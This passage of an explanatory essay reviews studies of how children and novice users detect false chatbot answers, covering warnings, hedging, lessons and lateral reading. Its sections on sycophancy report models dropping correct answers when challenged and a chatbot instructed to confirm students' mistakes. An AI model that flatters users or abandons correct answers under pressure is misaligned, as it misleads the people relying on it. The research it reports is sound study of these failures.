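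Children also clearly fail, in some cases, to use what they know. The girls who accepted the wrong product could have checked it. Dangol and colleagues retell a *New York Times* report about eighth graders, aged about 13, who were researching prophets. An AI-assisted search returned the claim that Moses "got chocolate stains out of T-shirts", and they wrote it down. They presumably knew that T-shirts are modern, but they were collecting facts for an assignment, not judging them. Adults also miss errors when they are focused on another task, so these cases don't show that age is to blame.

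Metacognition is the most plausible reason age itself might matter. Brown and Gummerum cite research showing that young learners are poor at judging whether they know something. A child who doesn't realise that she knows nothing about a topic has no reason to look it up. But there is little direct evidence that this affects how children judge chatbots. Abdelghani and colleagues found that pupils who reported better control over their own thinking behaved in ways that led to better answers. In the study by Clerc and colleagues, scores on questionnaires about metacognition and attitudes to AI did not reliably predict what pupils did. Questionnaires may be a poor measure of metacognition, since a pupil who misjudges her own knowledge may also misjudge her metacognition.

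Children may also miss false answers because they defer more to apparent authorities. They spend much of their day learning from people who know more than they do, so accepting such answers usually serves them well. One of the Shanghai teenagers said "I'll definitely believe" the chatbot's choice when unsure between options on a test question. That is often the right decision for someone who is unsure, but deference becomes a problem when a pupil gives up a correct answer that she had good reasons for. Adult novices in the statistics course also felt that the chatbot knew better, so researchers would need to compare the two groups directly to find out whether children defer more.

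Finally, children have had less time to learn where information comes from. The girls in the guessing game described ChatGPT as an advanced Alexa or a kind of Google, and expected it to be as good at arithmetic as a calculator. In the physics lesson, one group trusted ChatGPT because they thought it had knowledge of previous research. Such beliefs can make a pupil accept an answer even on a subject she knows well. Older students can hold them too. Shoufan and Esmaeil found that some final-year computer engineering students thought a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

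## Do critical thinking and experience with AI protect a user?

Someone who doesn't know enough to contradict a false answer might still catch it by thinking critically. But critical thinking consists of several abilities, and a person can have one without the others. Researchers can test at least four of them:

- suspecting that an answer may be wrong, even if nothing about it looks odd
- knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, which is part of metacognition
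- reasoning about the answer, for example by redoing a calculation
- checking the answer against another source

The pupil who reads the false account of Sweden's switch to driving on the right has good reason to look it up if she suspects that it may be wrong and realises that she knows nothing about Swedish traffic law. Reasoning won't help her much and could even mislead her, because the false account sounds more likely than the true one. Careful reasoning would be enough to check a multiplication, but for this she needs a second source.

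### A hallucination in assessed coursework

In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen tested 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school. Their coursework for a compulsory econometrics course included a ChatGPT answer that contained false content. Only 20% of the students identified the hallucination.

Four in five students missed the error, even though they had a reason to be suspicious and the means to look things up. According to Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, which gives the researchers' own account, the question was worth 15% of the coursework grade. The instructions were to evaluate the econometrics and ignore the style, and students had plenty of resources for checking.

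Students who did well academically, interpreted results well and wrote well were more likely to catch false answers about econometrics, as were those who were sceptical of AI. Skill at applying memorised knowledge helped less. Dang and Nguyen conclude that critical thinking plays a crucial role, and it probably does, but interpreting a regression is also part of knowing econometrics. A student who can do a calculation but can't explain the result knows less about the subject than one who can. The study is therefore weak evidence that these students have a general skill that would also help them catch a false answer about history.

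The finding about scepticism is hard to interpret because the researchers surveyed attitudes to AI after the course had published solutions and warned students about hallucinations. If their measure of scepticism comes from that survey, the exercise may have made some students sceptical. The coursework also contained no correct AI answer for comparison, so nobody knows how many correct answers the sceptics would have rejected.

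By the final exam, the students who had found the error did no better than those who had missed it, which is surprising if finding it was a sign of academic strength. Dang and Nguyen attribute this to feedback on the coursework, which they say closed the gap. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the answer in August 2023, so the 20% is weak evidence of how students would do with newer models' errors.

(The researchers also told a random half of the students how few had found the error, to see whether this made them more cautious. Only 43 students answered the survey. The text of Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* describes the informed group as less confident about spotting AI errors, but its table shows the opposite, so the result is unusable.)

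### Saying "I don't know" when an answer is available

The coursework required students to judge an answer, but in ordinary use a person first has to decide whether she knows enough to answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this decision, with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the hairstyle of Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about, so that a language model would have to guess. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers counted a blank or "I don't know" as an abstention, but counted a tentative reply such as "green?"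 as an answer.

In Study 1a, some participants could ask the model each question, and abstentions fell from 36% without the model to 6% with it. The tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used recorded wrong answers instead. In that study, abstentions fell from 44% to 3%.

The other three experiments paid only some participants for accuracy. Those participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much like an AI summary in a search engine.

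| | Abstained, without AI | Abstained, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The share of right answers fell, so some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. If the AI had only led people to guess when they would otherwise have abstained, that share could not have dropped.

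Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged about 30 and got 28% of the questions right, so as a group they judged their knowledge fairly well. Those with AI averaged 76 and got 10% right. Participants' metacognition seems to have been adequate only when they weren't given an AI answer.

Paying participants helped a little. In Study 2, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. With AI available, payment raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. It raised abstentions by about 6 points in Studies 3 and 4 but had no clear effect on them in Study 2. The researchers predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstaining but found no sign of this.

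Under this payment rule, participants should expect to gain from answering only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, paid participants with AI lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, while those without it lost about 8 cents. A participant who wrote "I don't know" for all six would have lost nothing.

These results don't show how often AI misleads people in general, because the researchers chose questions that their model would get wrong. In July 2026 they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often answered correctly. All three failed to identify the car that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a blue Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was that she had no car of her own, and Claude's was a different Toyota. Participants who accepted every answer from one of these models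 would probably have done better than those working alone.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test AI that is usually right. They also didn't compare AI with other sources of advice. If a friend who had seen *Momo* said the turtle was red, most people would also stop saying "I don't know". The experiments therefore show that people are much less willing to abstain when an answer is available, but they don't show that an AI's answer has a stronger effect than a confident friend's.

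### Puzzles that anyone could check

Reasoning could do little to help people who had forgotten the colour of a turtle. It can help with the puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which people can solve with some thought but which invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

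Across three experiments, 1,372 people each tried to solve seven such puzzles. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and then followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

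Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as with a calculator. The drop from 46% to 32% is good evidence that the chatbot misled some people who would otherwise have found the right answer.

It is harder to tell whether those people stopped thinking, because the experiment recorded their answers and whether they opened the chat, but not their reasoning. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who has already thought "10 cents" and then sees the same answer in the chat has no obvious reason to think again. Shaw and Nave accept that even complete deference may be sensible if a person has good reason to think the chatbot is better at puzzles than she is.

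In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) did better when the chatbot was wrong and followed fewer of its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when it was wrong, but this seems to be mainly because they consulted it less. They weren't reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer once they had read it. In the second experiment, neither trait predicted how often people followed the chatbot, though the pooled data from all three experiments linked both traits to resisting its wrong answers. People who trusted AI more also followed the chatbot more, and this pattern was more consistent than the link with either trait.

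Time pressure doesn't seem to be the main reason people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. A 30-second limit per puzzle made them worse at solving puzzles alone, but they followed about as many wrong answers with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

Payment and feedback made a much bigger difference. In the third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

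| When people consulted the chatbot | Ordinary conditions | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 20% | 42% |
| Right answers rejected | 12% | 8% |
| Gap between the two | 8 points | 35 points |

People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rejecting more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones. This also shows that many of them could have caught the errors all along. They still accepted 58% of the wrong answers.

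The gain looks much larger than the effect of payment on the film questions, perhaps because people could work out the puzzles or because the feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Ordinary chatbot users get neither, unless they notice the consequences of a wrong answer.

### What users think they are checking

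Critical thinking also involves checking answers. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Just over half of the useful comments described relying on impressions, most often that an answer seemed illogical or unexpected. The other 46% described checking the answer. Of those, 70% mentioned using an outside source, such as lecture slides, or running the code, and 30% mentioned going back to the same model. These are percentages of comments rather than students, and students may check less often than they say.

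How people check an answer depends partly on how they think the model produced it. Fifty-two of the students tried to explain why models hallucinate. Many said, broadly correctly, that models predict likely words instead of retrieving verified facts. Others blamed bugs in the code, bad prompts or errors in the training data. Some thought the model searches a store of information, and one wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned".

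That belief misleads a user about what counts as evidence. If a chatbot looked up Marta Lindqvist's birthday in a database, an exact date would mean that it had found a record. Getting the same date a second time would suggest that the user had read the record correctly, and if the user asked for the source, the chatbot could say where the record came from. But a model without web search can write an exact date without any record to support it, repeat the date because it is already in the conversation, and then make up a plausible reference.

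The belief also suggests that errors come only from missing or faulty records in a database. A student who thinks this will rightly be wary of obscure topics, especially if she thinks the model makes something up when its search fails. But she will trust the model too much on familiar topics, where models sometimes misstate facts they can get right, as when Llama named the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal.

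Web search makes chatbots more confusing, because a chatbot may look up some answers and not others. A user then has to notice whether it searched for the answer they are reading.

Understanding how models work could have helped with the film questions. Someone who knows that a model learns mostly from text might wonder whether anyone has written down the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. But this benefit is a guess, because the survey didn't test whether students who believed in the database caught fewer errors. Shoufan and Esmaeil also leave the link between students' reported strategies and their performance for future research.

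### Why "Are you sure?" is a weak test

The students who went back to the same model asked it for more detail, a source or its level of confidence. Questioning works well on people because someone who has bluffed often becomes vague or admits it. When a user types "Are you sure?" to a language model, the question becomes part of the prompt and the model predicts a reply. That reply may work through the problem again and correct a mistake, but it may also replace a correct answer with an apology and a wrong answer, or give a longer justification for a wrong answer.

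Small models are especially bad at handling challenges to their answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged a Qwen and a Llama model in several ways, including a plain "Are you sure?", a claim of authority and an emotional appeal. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, but corrected a wrong answer only 12.5% and 14% of the time. The plain question made the Qwen model abandon right answers more often than a claim of authority did, while the Llama model gave way most often to emotional appeals.

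*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared eight models from the same two families and found that larger models did better when challenged. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters abandoned 31% of its right answers, 3.9 times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. The two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters abandoned right answers at 0.7 times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. The researchers had predicted that challenges would do more harm than good at every size, but they report that they were wrong.

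Even equal rates are bad news for the user of a good chatbot, because most of its answers are right to begin with. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. A challenge changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

Accuracy rises only if more wrong answers are corrected than right answers are lost. This happens when *a*, the share of answers that are right at first, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the chance of correcting a wrong answer and *k* is the chance of abandoning a right one. For a model that is right 96% of the time, *c* must be more than 24 times *k*.

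Some models do well by this standard. When *Room to Reconsider* allowed full-length replies, accuracy fell for only one combination of model and test, by 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance. The small Qwen3-4B answered 86% of questions correctly in one test. Given how often it abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones when challenged, challenges would have helped it at any initial accuracy up to 93%. If those rates stayed the same on easier questions, of which it answered 96% correctly, challenges would lower its accuracy.

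Suppose a chatbot gives 500 answers, 20 of them wrong. When challenged, it corrects half of the wrong ones and abandons 5% of the right ones.

| First answer | Changes when challenged | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Right (480) | 24 | 456 |
| Wrong (20) | 10 | 10 |

A user who always accepts the chatbot's latest answer ends up with 34 wrong answers instead of 20. Changed answers are still more likely to have been wrong at first: 10 of the 34 that changed (29%) were, compared with 4% of all first answers. It makes sense to look up an answer that changes rather than assume the new version is better. Checking only those answers misses half of the wrong first answers, because they stay the same.

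It is hard to guess how often a commercial chatbot will abandon a right answer under pressure. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that seven of the most advanced models of their time differed greatly in how often they did so, even when their accuracy was similar. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested four leading models on 200 reasoning and maths questions and found that some gave up correct answers under pressure while others kept them.

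(A figure of 59% for how often models abandon right answers also circulates. Shoufan and Esmaeil take it from a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. As *PARROT* (2025) describes that study, its overall rate of about 58% includes changes in both directions, and most were from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) likewise explains that the study counts both as sycophancy.)

The wording of a challenge also affects which models change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged eleven frontier models on moral questions, sometimes by stating the opposite opinion and sometimes by disputing the answer without offering another. The models that changed their answers most after a stated opinion were generally not the ones that changed them most after a dispute. A user whose chatbot keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" therefore can't assume that it will do the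 same when told "I think it's June".

On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A new calculation is therefore more useful than an apology, at least to a user who can follow it. But when the researchers added a written derivation to the model's earlier answer, the derivation could keep the model from abandoning that answer, whether it was right or wrong.

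### When the chatbot agrees with a beginner

Users often question an answer because it conflicts with what they believe. If their belief is wrong, an agreeable chatbot will confirm it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with help from a very agreeable chatbot and the other with help from a less agreeable one.

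Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed one to support whatever the student believed and gave the other no such instruction. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's mistaken ideas for both chatbots. Because the first chatbot was instructed to be supportive, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots agree with mistakes. The second had help that an ordinary chatbot would lack, so the experiment may exaggerate how useful a frank chatbot would be.

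With the less agreeable chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance. With the agreeable one they achieved 5%, which was not statistically different from no improvement. Students brought similar numbers of mistaken ideas to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar extent. But the agreeable one confirmed their mistakes, and they then spent more time following useless advice. One student asked about an irrelevant problem, received code for it, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

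When asked to compare the two chatbots, only 7 of the 24 students described anything related to agreeableness. Another 5 mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 described no difference. On average, students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Some thought they had asked the agreeable chatbot worse questions, much as the Shanghai teenagers blamed their own prompts.

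A frank chatbot doesn't always help either. One student believed that a program wasn't overfitting (fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones). The less agreeable chatbot correctly said that it was, but the student was sceptical and ignored the advice, so the mistake went uncorrected. The student later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had disagreed.

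### Why studies of experience disagree

Many of these students used AI every day, and Bo and colleagues expected heavier users to have ways of coping with an agreeable chatbot. Before and after each task, students rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. Bo and colleagues estimated that the agreeable chatbot lowered lighter users' scores by about 22 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but heavier users' scores by only about 4. Yet heavier users were no more likely to notice that the chatbot was agreeable. The estimate is uncertain because the study had only 24 people, and it doesn't show what protected the heavier users.

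Larger studies conflict on whether experience with AI helps. In the statistics course with planted errors, people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report mistakes. But among the engineering students who judged physics solutions, frequent AI users tended to make fewer correct judgements.

Experience may make people readier to doubt any answer, which would explain both results. Experienced users would then report more errors in the statistics course, where the published result counts only reports of real errors. They would also reject more correct solutions in the engineering study, where most mistakes were of that kind. They would say "wrong" more often without being any better at telling when an answer was wrong. Neither study tested this explanation.

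"Experience" also meant different things in the statistics and engineering studies. The first looked at people's experience with chatbots, and the second at how often they used AI. A person who has a chatbot polish her emails every day uses AI often, but this gives her little practice at judging facts.

Frequent users may differ from other people to begin with. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the chatbot on two or more puzzles trusted AI more than those who rarely or never did, and enjoyed effortful thinking slightly less. The two groups had similar fluid intelligence. If heavy users make more mistakes in a survey, the reason may therefore be that they already trusted AI more before they began using it heavily.

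The most useful explanation for a teacher or parent is that people learn from experience only when they find out they were wrong. The computer engineering students mostly reported hallucinations in programming, maths and related subjects. Shoufan and Esmaeil attribute this to what the students knew and could check, since faulty code fails when they run it. A false date in a history essay produces no error message. A student can therefore use a chatbot daily for years and learn a lot about how often its code fails, but very little about how often it gets history wrong.

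## What helps inexperienced users catch false answers?

People seldom discover from everyday use that a chatbot's answer was wrong, so researchers have tried to help them with warnings, changes to chatbots and lessons. These measures improve people's judgement only if they widen the gap between the share of false answers people catch and the share of correct answers they wrongly reject. Making people more suspicious of every answer isn't enough, because they then reject more correct answers too.

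### Warnings on every answer

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of such a notice. They showed 419 American adults 18 questions each, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six of the answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a blatant one. For a question about the colour of the sun seen from space, the true answer was white, the subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue" and the blatant one was neon green. About half the participants saw a tag on every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

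| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle fabrications detected | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant fabrications detected | 48% | 57% |
| Average accuracy rating of true answers (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning helped people catch more false answers without making them doubt the true ones. But the gain was small, and people who saw the warning still missed about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications. They also "liked" and shared fabrications about as often as people who didn't see it. Two-thirds of the answers in the study were false, so the warning was warranted far more often than it would be on a current chatbot.

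*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) found a larger effect in a question-answering task. A standard warning raised the share of questions participants answered correctly from 64% to 81% when the model's output was mildly hallucinated, and from 56% to 69% when it was highly hallucinated. When the output was accurate, the warning lowered the share only slightly, from 100% to 97%.

These results are surprising, because a warning attached to every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can only prompt people to use what they already know. Most adults will realise that the sun isn't neon green if they stop to think, but thinking won't tell them Marta Lindqvist's birthday. Nahar and colleagues note that motivation doesn't improve detection unless people also have the ability or prior knowledge, so a general warning should help novices least.

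*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research on general warnings and finds weak and mixed evidence that they change behaviour. In one study it cites, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. The review adds that the organisation posting a disclaimer also advertises the product, and the advertising can cancel out the disclaimer.

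*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners that stayed on screen while 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A plain notice that the chatbot was an AI had no significant effect on people's opinion of it. Blunter banners about its flattery changed their opinion but hardly changed how much its advice influenced them. People may respond differently to false facts than to advice about their own lives, so this is only indirect evidence about hallucinations.

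Warnings may also become less effective over time. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes "warning fatigue", in which people who see a notice repeatedly start treating it as background text. It also suggests that some readers may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

Pupils may react to a warning in ways its designers didn't intend. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a classroom experiment with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo, who solved equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes, while others were told only to read the fox's messages carefully. The first group asked Maddox for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but made about as many errors as the second. All of the hints were correct,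 so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning would have helped anyone catch a false one.

### Doubt that varies from answer to answer

In their 2026 follow-up to the statistics course with planted errors, Li and colleagues tested a version of the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect responses, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

Constant uncertainty has the same flaw as a general warning, since learners see the same doubt whether an answer is right or wrong. They can respond by using the chatbot less, but then they miss its correct explanations as well as its errors. This could explain the mixed results. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the uncertainty signal more credible and keep learners engaged even when they stop using the chatbot.

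Expressions of doubt are much more useful if they appear mainly on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 40 of them false, and hedges on 60% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones.

| | False | True | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 24 | 96 | 20% |
| Unhedged answers | 16 | 864 | 1.8% |

A user who looks up only the hedged answers makes 120 checks and finds 24 errors. She would need about 600 checks to find that many by checking answers at random. Checking only the hedged answers still misses 16 errors, because models also make some errors with high confidence.

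In the experiments described earlier, Steyvers and colleagues found that people judge answers better when the wording matches the model's real confidence. Steyvers says developers can train models to write this way, according to UC Irvine (2025). This training is a milder alternative to training models to abstain.

There is also some evidence that students check answers more often when a chatbot expresses doubt. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues, a different team at the University of Chicago, gave 19 high-school students questions about current events. Some students asked a chatbot whose training text was too old to contain the answers. When the chatbot simply stated an answer, students checked it against another source 3 times out of 16. When it implied that its knowledge was incomplete, they checked 3 times out of 6, and when it recommended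 checking, 3 times out of 4. These numbers are tiny, and the researchers didn't control which wording each student saw. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which the effect of hedging depended on how the model phrased it.

Tiffany Li's team also tested making the chatbot's answers shorter. Learners became better at detecting errors involving logical fallacies, but they didn't consult other resources more often.

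Shorter answers help learners catch only some kinds of errors. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The highest-paid employee's salary triples, so the median salary rises." A learner who knows that the median is the middle value can see that this doesn't follow, and she is more likely to notice the mistake in a short answer than in one that runs to four paragraphs. But a shorter answer doesn't help her notice a wrong date. This may be why Steyvers and colleagues, who used a wide range of exam questions, found that people were no better at judging nine-word answers than long ones.

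Readers who lack the relevant knowledge need new information to catch a false answer, and some designs provide it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* summarises research in which explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources encouraged them to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing web search results helped people detect hallucinations. A novice can see that a web page contradicts a chatbot's answer even if she doesn't know which is right.

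Participants in that experiment also rated the model lower after learning that its outputs were inaccurate. This is awkward for a company, because the feature that helps users most may make its product look worse. The lower ratings may also reflect the effort of reading the extra material, which people who had chosen to look something up might appreciate more.

### Lessons about how chatbots fail

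The easiest lesson to provide is a page of text. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The text, which took about four minutes to read, explained that ChatGPT predicts tokens, described its limitations with examples of hallucinations, and gave tips for using it. A control group read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT suggestion they could accept or reject. Half the suggestions were wrong.

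A two-hour workshop had better results. Clerc and colleagues gave it to 76 of the 116 French pupils, aged 13 to 15, in their study, which also supplied some of the earlier evidence on poor prompts. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts, half of which left out important details.

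In the table, the correct response is to reject a wrong suggestion or a poor prompt and to accept a right suggestion or a good prompt.

| | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, control group | 44.1% | 19.1% | 25.0 points |
| Estonia, after the text | 51.3% | 36.8% | 14.5 points |
| France, control group | 33.3% | 20.8% | 12.5 points |
| France, after the workshop | 48.5% | 25.6% | 22.9 points |

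In Estonia, the only statistically significant change was that students rejected more correct suggestions. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better judges, although 36 students are too few to be sure. Students who spent more time on wrong suggestions rejected more of them, but the same was true of correct suggestions. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 study in which a five-minute text led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and reject fewer correct ones, so a short text may sometimes work.

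The French workshop mainly changed how pupils handled poor prompts. Pupils who attended accepted 51.5% of them, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final answers scored slightly higher, 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. Only pupils in the control group tended to do worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own. However, Clerc and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in pupils' ability to tell good prompts from poor ones, as measured by d′.

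The study has several other weaknesses:

- Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start.
- They excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If these were the less keen pupils, leaving them out makes the workshop look better than it was.
- Pupils mostly used GPT-4o mini, an old model.
- The test came two days after the workshop, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted.

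The workshop's most important limitation as evidence about hallucinations is that the chatbot's bad answers were generic or incomplete, with no planted fabrications. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources. It taught pupils to ask whether an answer does what they wanted, and a complete, well-organised false answer passes that test.

The Chicago study tested a lesson that dealt directly with fabrications. Before the lesson, all 19 students agreed that language models can produce inaccurate information, yet 9 of them accepted a chatbot's answers about current events without checking. The two-and-a-half-hour lesson covered knowledge cutoffs, sycophancy, invented citations and ways to verify an answer. Afterwards, on a similar set of questions, only one student accepted an answer without checking it.

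In a second exercise, students had to find ten sources for a debate. The number who submitted at least one non-existent source fell only from 7 to 4, although 18 of the 19 students could now explain why models invent sources. Three of those four had checked their facts in the other exercise.

Grace Li and colleagues suggest that effort explains much of the difference. Typing a question into a search engine is as easy as typing it into a chatbot, but finding and opening ten sources is tedious. Feedback may also have mattered, because students had learned which of their current-events answers were wrong but not which of their sources were fake. One student who switched to a search engine said, "Last time, LLM lied to me". The study had no control group, so practice or the feedback could account for some of the improvement.

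Younger children can start with errors they can see. Dangol and colleagues built AI Puzzlers, a game with 12 coloured-grid puzzles. In each one, a child studies pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The child can then ask GPT-4o to solve the same puzzle and explain its solution, and give it hints when it fails.

The game makes errors easy to catch because the child has her own answer before she sees the AI's and can compare the two grids at a glance. She may also see a sensible-sounding explanation next to a plainly wrong grid, which is a good way to learn that the two can occur together. The researchers tried the game in two design sessions, not in a controlled trial, and didn't test whether the children later caught more errors in written answers. Newer models solve many more puzzles of this kind, so a teacher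 may need to keep an old model for the lesson.

### Leaving the answer to check it

When professional fact-checkers visit an unfamiliar web page, they soon open new tabs to find out what other sources say about it, a method called lateral reading. It suits novices because it relies on other people's knowledge. It can help them both reject false answers and accept true ones they had doubted.

West Hills College's *How can I fact-check the information* recommends that users pick out a specific claim in a chatbot's answer and follow the link, if there is one, to see whether the page exists and supports the claim. Even if it does, they should also search for the claim itself. Kalamazoo College adds that users should ask who would know about the topic and what the AI has assumed, and repeat the process for every claim.

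Readers are most likely to skip the step of opening a source once they have found that it exists. Suppose a pupil is writing about textbook design, and a chatbot gives her this invented answer: "Printing text in high-contrast colours helps pupils remember it (Reber and Schwarz, 1999)."

1. She writes down the claim, which is that high contrast improves memory.
2. She opens a new tab and searches for the authors and year. The paper is real. It is called "Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth", and the names and date match. If she stopped here, she would accept the claim.
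3. She reads the summary and looks for anything about memory. This is the study with "Osorno is in Chile", which measured whether people believed legible statements more, so it doesn't support the claim.
4. She searches for the claim without the authors' names, because it could still be true. She finds a 2011 study that reported nearly the opposite, that people remember more from fonts that are harder to read, and later studies that failed to find this effect.
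5. She leaves the claim out, or writes only that legible statements seem more believable and cites the paper for that.

The pupil doesn't need to know any psychology beforehand, but she needs to read the summary carefully enough to notice that believing something differs from remembering it. A novice may not be able to spot a similar distinction in a court judgment or a technical paper.

Chatbots often cite real sources that are irrelevant to the text. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes an assignment in which chemistry students wrote essays with chatbots and had to verify every reference. Of the 456 references, 47% contained at least one fabricated element. Only 58% of the references that students confirmed as authentic were relevant to the essay.

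The fabricated detail was usually the year, issue or volume, so a student who rejects a reference at the first mismatch may miss a real paper. Searching for the title is a better test.

Trials suggest that schools can teach lateral reading. In Education Week, Sam Wineburg describes his team's controlled study in Lincoln, Nebraska, in which pupils taught the method nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices about sources. In a Canadian study, seven hours of teaching led to a sixfold increase in students' use of fact-checking techniques. Both studies concerned web sources, not chatbot answers. The Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* and Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, a 60-minute lesson from Stanford, apply lateral reading to chatbots, but they are teaching materials rather than trials.

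Readers can look up who published a web page and reject the whole page if the publisher is untrustworthy. Looking up the company behind a chatbot won't show whether a particular sentence in its answer is true, so they have to check each claim separately, which takes much longer.

The Michigan students often spent more than an hour on their references, yet fabricated ones still appeared in 49% of the final reports, despite a library lecture and explicit instructions. Few pupils will do this much checking for ordinary homework. They could more realistically check the claims that matter most to their work and the kinds that models often invent, such as references, exact figures and details about obscure people.

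### Should the basics come first?

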